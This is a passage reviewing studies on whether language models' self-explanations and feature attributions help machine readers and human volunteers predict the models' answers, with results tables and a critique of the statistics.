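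*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models' explanations of their own answers are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, and that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit them, partly because the same model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question again. Mayne and colleagues recorded only one answer to each question, so some differences between similar cases may have been random. No explanation could help predict those differences, which would make the measured gains too small, if anything. But a gain shows only that an explanation helps with prediction, which it can do without describing how the model reached its answer.

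In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth compared models' own explanations with feature attributions put into words. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The reader, GPT-5-mini, saw a model's answer to one question and predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows the gain in exactly matching answers over 1,204 question pairs.

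| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |

Putting an attribution into words does not guarantee that it will help. Influential words, the closest equivalent here to a LIME list, did not help on their own. Quoting the most influential sentence in a fixed template worked well, but most of the benefit disappeared when a language model rewrote the attribution more fluently.

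About three quarters of the large gain from step-by-step reasoning came from information about the passage that would help in predicting any model. When the reader used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, the gain was still 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself. In one example that comes close to leakage, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentions the Office of Eastern Medicine, and the next question was when that office was founded.

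Hong and Roth also trained small "student" models to imitate the answers, with or without explanations, and then tested them all without explanations. This is closer to the forward test that people take. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently helped the students. Attributions had helped a machine reader that had access to them, but training with attributions did not reliably improve the students' performance once the attributions were removed.

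*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, mentioned earlier, tested people. Its 28 student volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700 in each round. If the predictions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −3 to +7 percentage points, so the true gain could easily be zero. Average confidence, however, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

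Machine readers appeared to gain far more from the same kinds of explanation, about 30 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for the stronger GPT-4.1. But they could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose. In one typical condition, GPT-4.1 answered 77% of questions without explanations and 92% with them, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 86% to 88%. Counting each declined question as a coin toss cuts the gain from 15 points to about 7. (Some other rows of the published results can't be right, because they contain more correct answers than answers.)

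The machine readers also matched people's individual judgements poorly. On the questions that people had answered too, GPT-3.5 made the same prediction as they did about 60% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 57%. Random guessing would agree about half the time.

The volunteers' written reasons suggest why the explanations helped so little. People did well when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, but often it didn't. One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4's answer was no, because they have the wrong shape and weight and would get damaged. The follow-up was about Oscars modified to match the size, shape and weight of real pins, and the explanation doesn't show which of the original objections would remain. On follow-ups that changed a condition like this, people were right 36% of the time without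 explanations and 40% with them, both worse than a coin toss.
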